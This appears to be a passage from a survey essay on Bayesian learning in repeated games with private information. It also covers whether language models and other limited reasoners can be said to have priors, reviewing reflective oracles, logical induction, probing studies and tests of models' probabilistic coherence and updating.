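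The general theorem covers players with any discount factor below 1. It starts from a two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria all use every action. Before play begins, it adds small random amounts to each player's payoffs, which only that player sees. If these amounts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of the forecasts doesn't go to zero. Play also doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. The proof is harder for patient players because they might use elaborate conditional plans. Foster and Young show that if both players forecast well, they must both randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires an exact coincidence among their payoffs. The result holds for every prior and every way of learning from observed actions.

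This theorem concerns private information directly. Ann's forecasts fail even when nothing is wrong with her prior over Bob's tastes. Foster and Young consider the case in which her beliefs correctly reflect everything that play has revealed about his payoffs. Her forecasts are then right on average across all the people Bob might be, but wrong about almost every one of them individually. For example, she may give heads a probability of one half when some of those people are certain to show heads and the rest are certain to show tails.

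Whether that counts as failure depends on what one expects of her. Nachbar suggests that predicting the particular rival can be too strong a requirement when players have private types, and that the right target is the rule that connects a rival's type with his behaviour. Ann may be doing well by that standard, which seems fairer for someone who can't see Bob's tastes. But the conflict between learnability, consistency and diversity reappears for beliefs about such rules. The theorem also assumes perfect rationality, so it doesn't cover a bounded player who tosses a coin whenever two actions are almost equally good.

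### Reflective oracles

Instead of learning from experience, Ann and Bob could try to compute what the other will do. But if each runs the other's program, Ann's program simulates Bob's program simulating Ann's, and neither ever finishes. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein and colleagues described an idealised device that avoids this regress, called a reflective oracle. It works as follows:

1. Any program may put a question to the oracle of the form "Does program $T$, given input $x$, output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" Program $T$ may itself consult the oracle.
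2. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, it may give either answer, or choose at random.
3. The answers affect what the programs do, and what the programs do determines which answers are correct. A reflective oracle is a fixed point of this process, that is, a complete set of answers that are correct given how the programs behave when they receive them.

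Such a fixed point can exist even with programs built to contradict the oracle, but only because the oracle can randomise. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs 1 only if the answer is no. Let $a$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability $1-a$. If $a=1$, the program never outputs 1, so yes was wrong. If $a=0$, it always outputs 1, so no was wrong. But if $a=1/2$, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Matching pennies likewise has a Nash equilibrium only if the players can randomise.

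Ann can use the oracle to forecast any program without running it. She asks whether the program shows heads with probability above 1/2 and, if the answer is yes, whether the probability is above 3/4. Each answer halves the range in which the probability can lie. She can also use the oracle to find her best response. Suppose under her current beliefs, heads is worth $V_H$ and tails is worth $V_T$, both between 0 and 1. She writes a program that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12(1+V_H-V_T)$, asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2, and shows heads if the answer is yes. If the two values are equal, the oracle's answer breaks the tie, possibly at random.

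Ann's best response is therefore itself a program that consults the oracle. All such programs fit on one infinite list, and a prior can give each of them positive probability, for instance 1/2 to the first, 1/4 to the second and so on. If Bob has such a prior, it includes Ann's strategy, and hers includes his in the same way. (Some programs on the list run forever without any output. The oracle fills the gap by assigning the missing probability to one action or another.)

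Leike and colleagues used this idea for the first formal solution to the grain of truth problem, with a set that contains every computable strategy. They focused on games that the players don't know in advance. A Bayesian player may do badly in such games even with a grain of truth, because if it thinks an untried action could do permanent harm, it will never try the action and never learn whether it was right. They therefore used Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. In any computable game, the probability that each such player is within ε of a best response goes to 1 over time. Wyeth and colleagues later added a proof for the case that Kalai and Lehrer had studied, in which Bayesian players know the repeated game and always best-respond. In matching pennies, such players end up randomising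 almost evenly if they care little about the future.

The solution avoids Nachbar's theorem by giving up part of the diversity condition. The set contains a randomising strategy that, in round $t$, does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for the $t$-th program on the list. Every deterministic program is on the list, so this strategy is certain to act differently from each one in some round. The strategy therefore has no deterministic counterpart in the set.

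Wyeth and colleagues' way around Foster and Young's theorem is less reassuring. They use a countable set of strategies, so the rewards can't be perturbed by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also completes the programs that never finish, and how it does so affects the exact probabilities in the players' priors. The completions can therefore match the priors to the payoffs to produce the necessary exact ties between actions. Ordinary agents with private payoffs have no reason to expect such a match.

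Also, no program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce an endless series of guesses that approach the right answers. But an agent that has to act now must rely on its current guess, with no way to tell how close it is.

All players must also consult the same oracle. Suppose Ann and Bob win only if they go to the same side, and each asks the oracle where the other will go. The answers "both left" and "both right" are each consistent, and a shared oracle picks one of them. With two different oracles, Ann may confidently go left while Bob goes right, and her prior may not cover a strategy that relies on his oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption, which they find hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture,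 or subagents within one mind. For agents that have never interacted, a shared oracle assumes much of the coordination that one would want a theory of learning to explain.

### Language models that sample from a posterior

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, needs no oracle. The paper's theorem is about agents that draw one hypothesis about the rival's strategy from their posterior and play a best response to it. Kang considers this a better model of language models than exact maximisation of expected payoff. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the agent has credence $p_k$ in the $k$-th hypothesis, then sampling costs it at most

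$$1-\sum_k p_k^2,$$

which is the probability that two independent draws differ. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1 the cost is at most 0.18, and with 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 0.02. The randomness therefore stops mattering as the posterior settles on one hypothesis. Under further assumptions, play ends up close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game.

To avoid Nachbar's result, Kang relies on a 2022 paper by Thomas Norman. Norman's idea was that players need to forecast and respond well only along the path that play actually takes, not after histories that never occur. He found that even this is impossible in one class of games, which Kang excludes. In those games, any player could end up with less than the lowest payoff the rival could otherwise force on her if she announced an action in advance and let him respond in his own interest. Battle of the sexes is not in the class, because a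 player who announces her favourite place gets her way. But matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are, so Kang's theorem does not resolve the difficulty that Foster and Young found.

The theorem also makes strong assumptions about the language models: they update as Bayesians, their priors don't exclude anything that actually happens, and the finite list of strategies they sample from contains the rival's real one.

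To support Bayesian updating, Kang cites theoretical and experimental work on how models learn from the examples in a prompt. This work concerns repeated, stationary settings, where what is being learned doesn't change. Kang replies that a learning rival also follows one fixed strategy, if the strategy includes how the rival reacts to events. That is true by definition, but such a strategy is much harder to infer than a fixed pattern in a prompt, so the cited work doesn't establish that models can infer it. To argue for treating language models as samplers, Kang also cites a finding that the probabilities they state don't fit their decisions well. The same finding makes it doubtful that a model's stated distribution over the rival's strategies is its actual belief.

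Kang acknowledges that the assumption that models exclude nothing is a modelling requirement. Language models do not satisfy it merely because they give some probability to every possible next word. This guarantees only that no finite history has probability zero, while the condition also applies to events that concern the whole infinite course of play. Suppose Ann forecasts heads with probability 1/2 in every round, whatever has happened before. She gives every sequence of $n$ rounds a positive probability, $1/2^n$, but she gives "heads forever" a probability of zero. If Bob shows heads forever, she never learns to expect it.

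The finite list brings back the original problem, because Ann's list has to contain Bob's real strategy. If Bob also samples from a posterior and best-responds, his strategy is that entire procedure, which randomises and depends on everything that has happened, so Ann's list has to contain a player like herself. Kang argues that the lists in the paper's simulations easily satisfy the assumption, since they consist of distinct deterministic strategies and a single wrong forecast eliminates a wrong one. But eliminating wrong strategies doesn't ensure that the list contains the right one.

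In Kang's experiments, two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, an open-weight language model, received a ready-made list of strategies the other might use. They played each of five games for at least 200 rounds, with 20 runs per game. The prompt described a cooperative strategy and encouraged each copy to expect it from the other. Each copy picked its rival's likely strategy from the list, and a planning routine then simulated possible replies and chose the best. In rounds 190 to 200, these agents followed the cooperative path at least 99.5% of the time in every game. Without the planning routine, the same model with the same information never did, whether it chose its action directly or first predicted the rival's next move. When the agents had to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations, they followed the path 73% to 79% of the time with the routine and at most 15% without it.

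Kang interprets the result with known payoffs as a success that depends on favourable beliefs. Both players were copies of one model, with matching lists and the same hint about what to expect. Agents from different developers would have to come up with their own lists, and the experiments do not show whether each agent's list would include the other's strategy.

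## When a limited reasoner, or a neural network, counts as having a prior

An agent that isn't given a list of its rivals' possible strategies needs its own prior, and it isn't obvious what would count as a prior in a limited reasoner.

The best-known obstacle is logical omniscience, the requirement that a reasoner be certain of everything that follows logically from what she is already certain of. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, reprinted 2012), Hacking proposed a weaker standard. Anything a person doesn't yet know to be false counts as possible for her, and her credences are at fault only if she knows enough to see that bets based on them must lose. By this standard, the buyer who has the seller's accounts but hasn't done the week of analysis is not at fault for assigning a probability of 0.6 to a low reservation price.

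Some logical standard has to remain, since nobody should find "it is sunny and windy" more likely than "it is sunny". A natural idea is to hold people only to the obvious entailments. But Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that no single set of credences can meet that standard and go no further. To respect an entailment from A to B is to give B at least as much credence as A. Suppose the week of analysis consists of a thousand lines, each of which follows obviously from the one before. Then

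$$q(A_1)\le q(A_2)\le\dots\le q(A_{1000}),$$

so a buyer who is certain of the published figures has to be certain of the reservation price before she has done any sums. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, complain that some attempts to avoid logical omniscience just replace it with another unrealistic ideal, while others give up on logical competence altogether.

Limited reasoners also have no opinion on most questions, and form many of their opinions only when asked. A buyer who has never thought about the seller's family may put the chance that the seller has a brother in the trade at 0.2, or at 0.3 if another question has just reminded her that such firms are often family businesses. She held neither estimate before she was asked, and it is hard to see why either should count as her prior.

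### Keeping probability within limits

Leonard Savage restricted his theory of personal probability to "small worlds", descriptions of a decision that leave out most of the differences between possible states, because he did not think anyone could apply the theory to everything at once. In one of his examples, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth. Only two states matter, one in which the egg is good and one in which it is rotten. The buyer's two seller types are also a small world. Each type covers a huge number of detailed possibilities, but she doesn't need a credence in any of those possibilities to choose between offering 40 and offering 70.

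A small world may leave out something that matters. The buyer treats "getting the machine for 40" as a fixed result, but a machine that the seller would part with for 40 may be more likely to break down. Savage recognized that a small world could satisfy all his axioms and still yield different probabilities from a more detailed one. To find out whether hers does, the buyer would have to do the work that the small world was meant to save. Small worlds that she builds on different days may also give different probabilities. On Monday she gives 0.6 to the low type. On Tuesday she asks why a seller would accept 40, gives 0.2 to his being nearly bankrupt and 0.3 to his being about to retire, and can think of no other reason. Her probability for the low type is now 0.5, although she has learned nothing new about him.

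Elga and Rayo accept this sort of disagreement and build a theory on it. They represent an agent by a table that pairs each kind of situation with its own coherent probability distribution, and the agent maximises expected utility using the distribution for its current situation. In their example, someone doing a crossword can't complete a six-letter word that ends in MT. She knows how to spell "dreamt" and would agree at once that it ends in MT, but the word doesn't come to mind while she looks at the blanks. The table has one row for when the word is salient and another for when it isn't. An agent like this may have several definite priors, but "her prior over the seller's type" doesn't refer to any of them until someone specifies the situation.

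Another approach, logical induction, lets credences in logical statements change as the reasoner computes. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe it as a market. Each logical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's credence is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. If the prices of a statement and its negation always added up to $1.10, a trader could sell one share of each every day and make 10 cents each time, because exactly one of the two shares pays $1. Roughly, the prices form a logical inductor if no trader with a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits over time using a strategy that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for feasible computation.

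*Logical Induction* (2016) gives an algorithm that meets this condition. For any trader, there are prices at which the trader makes no trades. Each day the algorithm includes more traders, combines their trades into those of one "supertrader", and finds prices at which the supertrader doesn't trade. The prices needn't be coherent on any particular day. In slides titled *Logical Induction*, Critch requires only that the limit of the prices be coherent.

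A logical inductor could assign a credence to "the reservation price is 40" while it was still working through the accounts. But MIRI, the research institute behind this work, calls the algorithm inefficient in its announcement, *New paper* (2016), and the condition that defines a logical inductor concerns only the long run. Changing an inductor's credences on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it satisfies the condition. Two logical inductors could therefore enter the same negotiation with credences of 0.2 and 0.9, and the condition would give no reason to prefer either. Their credences also change as they compute, without new outside evidence, so anyone asking about such an agent's prior has to specify how long the agent has been computing.

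The buyer could also have imprecise credences, which means she has a set of distributions instead of one. Suppose her set contains every credence in the low type from 0.4 to 0.7. When the seller lists the machine at 90, she applies Bayes' rule to each member of the set, still assuming that a low type bluffs one time in four. Her range becomes 0.14 to 0.37, which is entirely below one half, so she should offer 70.

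Before the listing, offering 70 is better at 0.4 and offering 40 is better at 0.7, so she needs a further rule to decide. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes a rule under which she judges each option by the least favourable distribution in the set. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule an axiomatic basis in 1989. At worst, offering 40 is worth 0.4 × 60 = 24, while offering 70 is worth 30 for certain, so she offers 70.

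It isn't clear which sets are reasonable. Isaac Levi argued that the set should be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning* reports a problem with this. Suppose there are two sellers, and every distribution in the buyer's set treats their types as independent. One distribution gives each seller a probability of 0.2 of being low and another gives each 0.8, so the probability that both are low is 0.04 or 0.64. The equal mixture gives each seller 0.5 but gives 0.34 to both being low, where independence would require 0.25. With a convex set, the buyer would have to consider that one seller's type may be evidence about the other's, which none of her original distributions allowed. Using a set also leaves open what makes a prior hers, because the endpoints 0.4 and 0.7 are just as exact as 0.6 was.

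### Choices, internal states and predictions

Savage's answer was to look at choices. An act, in his terms, is a plan that yields some result in each state. Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences among all possible acts satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility under a single probability distribution over states and a single utility function. Decision theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem. It suggests a test for having a prior that anything capable of choosing could pass, whatever is going on inside it.

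No one can observe all of an agent's preferences, so Andrews recommends the version for limited data that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. Suppose the buyer can buy some claims that pay 1 if the seller is the low type and others that pay 1 if he is the high type.

- In the first round, a claim on "low" costs twice as much as a claim on "high", and she buys more of the claims on "low". If she doesn't seek out risk, she must think the low type at least twice as likely.
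- In the second round, the two claims cost the same, and she buys more of the claims on "high". Now she must think the high type at least as likely.

No single prior fits both rounds. If she had stopped after the first, any prior that gives the low type a probability of at least two thirds would fit. Echenique and Saito's condition extends this reasoning to any number of rounds and states, and a computer can check it efficiently.

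The objection to this test is that a belief and a utility can stand in for each other. Savage's distribution is unique only if a given result has the same utility in every state. Go back to the buyer with a credence of 0.6 in the low type, for whom offering 40 is worth 36 and offering 70 is worth 30. Imagine a second buyer whose credence is only 1/3, but who thinks a low reservation price would be a sign of a slump, in which money would be worth three times as much to her. For her, offering 40 is worth

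$$\tfrac13\times 3\times 60=60,$$

and offering 70 is worth

$$\tfrac13\times 3\times 30+\tfrac23\times 30=50.$$

The ratio is 6 to 5 for both buyers. Their ratios would also match for any other pair of bets on the seller's type, because multiplying the utilities in one state by three exactly offsets the lower odds on that state. The two buyers therefore make all the same choices, and both satisfy Savage's axioms, but one thinks the seller is probably a low type and the other thinks he probably isn't. Andrews mentions a version of Echenique and Saito's test that lets utility depend on the state. Buyers like the second one can pass that version, so passing it is weak evidence of what a buyer believes.

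One could look inside the agent instead. Goldstein and Levinstein investigate internal representations as well as dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. A program that stores 0.6 in a file seems to have a credence of 0.6, but only if the code that chooses its offers reads the file. If there is also an old file containing 0.9 that nothing uses, 0.9 isn't the program's credence. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein put on attributing beliefs to a language model. Roughly, the internal state should track the truth (accuracy), fit together with the model's other beliefs (coherence), work the same way across topics (uniformity), and guide what the model does (use).

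The last condition involves behaviour, so the trade-off between belief and utility arises again. A large network contains thousands of changing quantities, and a researcher with enough freedom to combine them could extract almost any number. The test is only convincing if the researcher fixes in advance how to read the state, or checks the reading on new cases.

Bruno de Finetti found a route from predictions to a prior. Suppose Ann assigns probabilities to whether a rival will bluff in each of an endless series of deals. Her predictions are exchangeable if the probability she gives to a record of bluffs and honest deals depends only on how many there are of each, and not on their order. De Finetti proved that there is then exactly one distribution $\pi$ over numbers $\theta$ between 0 and 1 such that she gives every record with $k$ bluffs in $n$ deals the probability

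$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\pi(\theta).$$

She predicts as if the rival had a fixed but unknown rate of bluffing, $\theta$, and she had the prior $\pi$ over it. For example, a program might store only the number of past observations, $n$, and the number of bluffs among them, $k$, and give the next bluff a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Its predictions are exchangeable and are exactly those of a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over the bluffing rate, even though the program does not store that prior explicitly.

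Exchangeability is a limiting assumption for private information because it rules out a rival who adapts. If Bob bluffs until someone catches him and then stops, the order of events matters. De Finetti's theorem suits a series of strangers from one population, or a rival who never changes, better than it suits the learning opponents that Kalai, Lehrer and Nachbar study.

Statisticians therefore also use a weaker condition, the martingale property, which requires an agent's expected future credence to equal its present credence. The buyer satisfies it. Before the listing, she gives 0.55 to an asking price of 90, which would take her credence in the low type to 0.27, and 0.45 to a lower price, which would take it to 1. The average is 0.55 × 0.27 + 0.45 × 1 ≈ 0.6, which is where she started. If the average had come out at 0.7, she would already expect the evidence to persuade her, and should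 have raised her credence in advance. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, write the condition for a language model that answers the same question over and over. If $\theta_n$ is the distribution it gives for its next answer after the answers $A_1,\dots,A_n$, then for all $n$ and $k$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{n+k}\mid A_1,\dots,A_n]=\theta_n.$$

Exchangeable predictions always have this property, but other predictions can have it too. Suppose Ann starts at 0.5 and after each deal moves her forecast halfway towards what just happened, so towards 1 after a bluff and towards 0 after an honest deal. A bluff followed by an honest deal leaves her at 0.375, and the reverse order leaves her at 0.625, so her predictions aren't exchangeable. But if her forecast is $c$, she expects it to be

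$$c\cdot\frac{c+1}{2}+(1-c)\cdot\frac{c}{2}=c$$

after the next deal. By her own lights, her forecast is certain to settle down in the long run, and the probabilities of the places where it might settle take over the role of a Bayesian posterior. Here it can only settle at 0 or 1, with a probability of one half each. She has never stored such an opinion, but she predicts as if the rival will end up either always bluffing or never bluffing.

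An agent can pass this test without learning anything. If Ann forecasts a bluff with probability 0.6 whatever happens, her expected future credence is always 0.6, so she passes. She predicts like a Bayesian who was certain of the bluffing rate from the start. In Kim and colleagues' version, the language model also generates the evidence itself, so the test measures whether its successive answers are consistent with each other, not how it would respond to news about the world.

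### Five candidates for a network's prior

A neural network computes a function from inputs to outputs, and numbers called weights determine which function. Training usually starts from random weights, so there is a probability distribution over functions before training on any data. Radford Neal showed in 1996 that, for a very wide network with one hidden layer, the outputs for any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. This follows from the central limit theorem, because each output is a sum of contributions from many independently drawn units. A statistician can condition this distribution on data by Bayes' rule, so it is a prior in the technical sense.

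Training also favours some functions over others that fit the data equally well. In 2021 Chris Mingard and colleagues compared how often ordinary training produced a given function with how often random weights that fit the training data would produce it. In small classification tasks, the two frequencies were strongly correlated, so training behaved roughly like sampling from a Bayesian posterior.

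Neither distribution is over another agent's type. Suppose a third of the functions that training might produce answer "low type" to a listing of 90. That fraction describes how the network might turn out, and doesn't mean that the finished network gives the low type a credence of one third. Similarly, a business school produces a mix of optimistic and pessimistic buyers, but the mix is not any graduate's opinion about sellers. These distributions still matter to Clifton's proposal that developers should coordinate on priors, because developers can influence what a network will later believe by choosing how to train it.

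The third candidate is the distribution that a trained network gives for what comes next after a particular prompt. In work from 2021, Samuel Müller and colleagues showed how to give such a network a known prior. Applied to the buyer's problem, the method is as follows:

1. Draw a seller's type from the chosen prior, say 0.6 low and 0.4 high.
2. Simulate the seller's behaviour, with low types listing at 90 one time in four.
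3. Train a network to predict the type from the listing, and repeat with a great many simulated sellers.

The usual training objective rewards the network most for giving the true posterior, so after a listing of 90 it should output about 0.27. Here the distribution really is over another agent's type. But the network may not store the prior of 0.6 anywhere, and 0.27 alone doesn't reveal it, because a prior of 0.5 with a bluffing rate of 0.375 gives the same posterior. Recovering 0.6 requires averaging the network's outputs over all the listings it might see, which works if the network is accurate and the listings occur as often as they did in training.

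A general-purpose language model has no such recipe behind it. Also in 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that it nevertheless performs implicit Bayesian inference. On their account, each training document reflects a hidden concept, and a model that reads a few examples in a prompt infers the concept behind them and predicts accordingly. If one of the concepts is "a seller who is bluffing", the model has something like a prior over types. Later evidence casts doubt on this idea. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) cite findings that language models violate exchangeability, weight evidence by its position in the prompt, and are Bayesian only on average over the possible orders of the evidence. Their own tests suggest that extended reasoning and the ability to run code make a large difference.

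Even a perfectly Bayesian predictor of text assigns probabilities to words, which can't be read directly as credences about the facts they describe. Its distribution after "The seller's lowest acceptable price is" covers whatever a document might say next, including a lie by the seller. To get a credence about the seller from this distribution, one has to separate the model's estimate of his price from its estimate of how people write about it.

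The fourth candidate is a belief that researchers decode from activations, the numbers that pass through a network as it runs. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict hidden facts about a game from the activations of a language model that was about to move. These facts included an opponent's private card, strategy and type. Game theorists call a distribution over such facts a belief. Sobotka and colleagues also trained a similar predictor directly on the information in the prompt. It did little better than chance at identifying the opponent's type, so the language model itself must have done much of the inference.

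Sobotka and colleagues say that beliefs in this sense needn't be beliefs as philosophers understand them. They define a belief as the most accurate information that a linear probe can extract, and a model may contain information that doesn't affect any of its moves. Priors pose an additional difficulty. Before the language model has seen anything that bears on the opponent's type, the best a probe can do is report how common each type was in the probe's training games. If the experimenter made 60% of those opponents aggressive, the probe will output 0.6, and if the experimenter made 90% aggressive, it will output 0.9, even though the language model is the same. A decoded probability can therefore be good evidence of what a model has inferred from play without being evidence of the model's prior.

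The last candidate is the probability a language model states when asked. It is easy to obtain and can be about anything a question can describe, including another agent's type. But a stated probability is text, which the model usually produces by sampling from its distribution over possible next words, and its offers may not reflect the same probability.

All three candidates that can concern another agent's type also depend on what "the model" refers to. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) distinguishes the underlying model, a single instance of it with a particular text in its context, and a persona the model adopts. Andrews suggests assigning the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing for coherence only within that role. Elga and Rayo's table fits this situation well because each row would pair a kind of prompt with a distribution. The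 same network could then be a trusting buyer under one set of instructions and a suspicious one under another.

### Whether a prior has to be exact

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that language models can never be ideally rational. Filbry and colleagues trace the argument to how models sample the words that express their probabilities. In a hypothetical case, a model prompted for the probability that the seller is a low type outputs "60%" seven times in ten and "70%" three times in ten. Prompted separately for the high type, it outputs "40%" and "30%" with the same frequencies. Each answer is reasonable, but the two add up to 100% only if the draws match, which has a probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. In the other 42% of cases, they add up to 90% or 110%, and someone who can bet against the model at its stated odds can choose bets that make a profit whichever type the seller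 is.

Always choosing the most likely word would remove the randomness but wouldn't make the answers coherent, since nothing in the procedure makes the most likely answer to one question fit the most likely answer to another. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) raises the more basic question of whether norms of coherence apply to language models at all. If Goldstein is right about stated probabilities, a model's statements are an unreliable guide to any prior it has, but it may still have one. No limited reasoner is ideally rational, because ideal rationality includes logical omniscience. If falling short of that standard meant having no prior, people wouldn't have priors either.

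On a more modest view, a prior is a useful description of an agent, in the way that a straight line can usefully describe scattered data. To test this, Smolin and Wilder asked a language model 16 differently worded questions about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. In one setting, the cases came from Werewolf, a game with secret roles, and the model had to judge whether another player was the werewolf. They then checked whether one number per case, inferred from some of the answers, would predict the rest.

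They point out that without restrictions any behaviour would pass the test, because a single real number can in principle encode any behaviour. So they required the probability of each decision to rise or fall steadily with the number, as it would for someone acting on a belief. This description fit the most capable models well and weaker ones poorly. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, also treat coherence as a matter of degree, and find that probabilities decoded from activations were seldom exactly coherent but usually close.

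These results make it reasonable to attribute approximate credences to the best models, at least on yes-or-no questions. But the results mostly concern posteriors, because a model that has read a Werewolf transcript has already seen plenty of evidence.

How precise an agent's credence needs to be also depends on the decision. After the listing, the buyer offers 70 whether her credence in the low type is 0.27 or 0.35, so an observer whose estimate is off by 0.08 still predicts her offer correctly. In matching pennies, a player who wins by matching should show tails if her credence that her opponent will show heads is 0.49, and heads if it is 0.51. An opponent who plays well will keep her credence close to 0.5, where an observer who knows it only approximately can't predict what she will do.

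## What tests of language models show about their beliefs

If a language model has a prior over a seller's type, the probabilities it states for the low type and the high type should add up to 1, however an experimenter words the questions. Those probabilities should change by the right amount when the seller lists the machine at 90, and the model should then make the offer that its posterior favours. Researchers have tested models in all these ways. Some models do well on some of the tests, and the results depend heavily on what is already in the conversation and on whether the model can reason step by step before it answers.

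### Whether a model's probabilities fit together

In 2024, Fabian Falck and colleagues ran an early test of whether language models satisfy the martingale property. According to Kim and colleagues, the models violated it in artificial tasks such as generating random numbers, and Falck and colleagues concluded that the models were not Bayesian in general.

In a test closer to ordinary use, Kim and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, one letter per line. Because only a few answers were possible, they could read the exact probability of each one from the network before every new line. These probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. If the model had the martingale property, they would on average have stayed where they started.

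During the drift, only the model's own answers are added to its context. Suppose the probability of answer B starts at 0.5 and averages 0.7 from the sixth answer on. Anyone who knows the pattern can predict this rise before the model starts answering, and it is unclear whether 0.5 or 0.7 is the model's credence in B. Kim and colleagues suggest that the early answers act as a summary of the model's uncertainty, because a run of identical letters indicates confidence and a mixture indicates doubt. The drift mostly disappeared when they supplied such a summary in advance by putting five answers from separate runs into the prompt. Fine-tuning the model for self-consistency also reduced the drift, without making its answers less accurate.

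A stable average is necessary for the martingale property, but Kim and colleagues point out that it isn't sufficient. The average could stay at 0.7 even if the probability of B reliably fell after a run of Bs and rose after a run of other letters. Someone who had seen the answers so far could then predict the next change.

Filbry and colleagues used an older test. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by an agent's own stated probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. Such a set exists exactly when the agent's probabilities break the laws of probability. Filbry and colleagues took questions about future events from a forecasting benchmark and checked three rules, with ten scenarios for each:

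- The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1.
- If one event implies another, it should not be the more probable of the two.
- Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.

In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it would not. Someone betting at those odds should be willing to pay $1.23 for two bets, exactly one of which will pay $1, and so would be certain to lose $0.23. The model gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, but a higher chance, 80%, that it would control at least 75%. It gave a 3% chance of "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but a 10% chance that the death toll would reach "four figures".

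Filbry and colleagues also tested Gemma-4-31B, a recent open-weight model, and Qwen-2.5-32B, an older one without a reasoning mode. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation. When the researchers asked the same questions within a single conversation, so that the model could see its earlier answers, violations became much rarer for all three models, falling to 3 of the 30 scenarios for Gemini and 1 for Gemma.

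The higher figures need careful interpretation. Filbry and colleagues counted every violation equally, so Gemini's answers of 50% for a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election and 55% for any other result count as much as its answers about Taiwan. The models also chose their words partly at random, which produces some violations by itself, as in Goldstein's argument. In one pair, the descriptions weren't quite equivalent. One said that courts would "block" certain restrictions on postal voting and the other that they would "strike down" those restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen's answers of 70% and 60% make sense on that reading but were counted as a violation. Still, none of this explains a total of 123%.

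Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules of probability but have no lasting representation shared across conversations. If so, a prior may belong to a model in a particular context rather than to the model itself. Suppose Gemini made its second answer consistent with its first. Asked first whether there will be a blockade, it would say 35%, then 65% for no blockade, but asked first whether there will be no blockade, it would say 88%, then 12% for a blockade. Each conversation would contain a coherent distribution, but the first would give a blockade almost three times the probability that the second does.

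An agent that deals with one seller in one long conversation may only need to be coherent within that conversation. Such coherence is less useful to a developer who wants to announce the agent's prior or agree on one with another developer, as Clifton proposed. The developer would also have to specify the whole prompt, possibly including the order of the questions.

### How models respond to evidence

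A second group of tests leaves the prior open and checks whether a model moves from it correctly. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, started from a form of Bayes' rule that compares two hypotheses $c_1$ and $c_2$ in the light of evidence $x$:

$$\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}=\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}.$$

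The left side is the change in the model's odds, and the right side is the change that Bayes' rule requires. Imran and colleagues measured both with the probabilities that a model gives to text. In one case, a speaker says they prefer reading social observers, and the text continues "My favourite author is". The left side comes from how much this remark raises the probability of "Jane Austen" relative to "William Shakespeare". The right side comes from how much more probability the model gives the remark after the speaker names Austen than after the speaker names Shakespeare. The correlation between the two sides over many such cases is the Bayesian coherence coefficient. It is 1 if the observed changes are exactly proportional to the required ones, and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

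Across 6,460 cases, the coefficient rose from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 140 million parameters to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with almost 15 billion. Its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906 across five model families. Every model's odds still changed too little, which a high coefficient doesn't rule out. The Qwen model's log odds changed about half as much as they should have.

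Suppose the buyer's credence in the low type starts at 0.7. A listing of 90 is four times as likely from a high type, so she should divide her odds on the low type by four, which lowers her credence to 0.37, and she offers 70. A buyer who shifts her log odds only half as far as she should divides the odds by two, ends up at 0.54 and offers 40. An observer who saw the 0.54 and assumed she had updated by Bayes' rule would conclude that she had started at 0.82.

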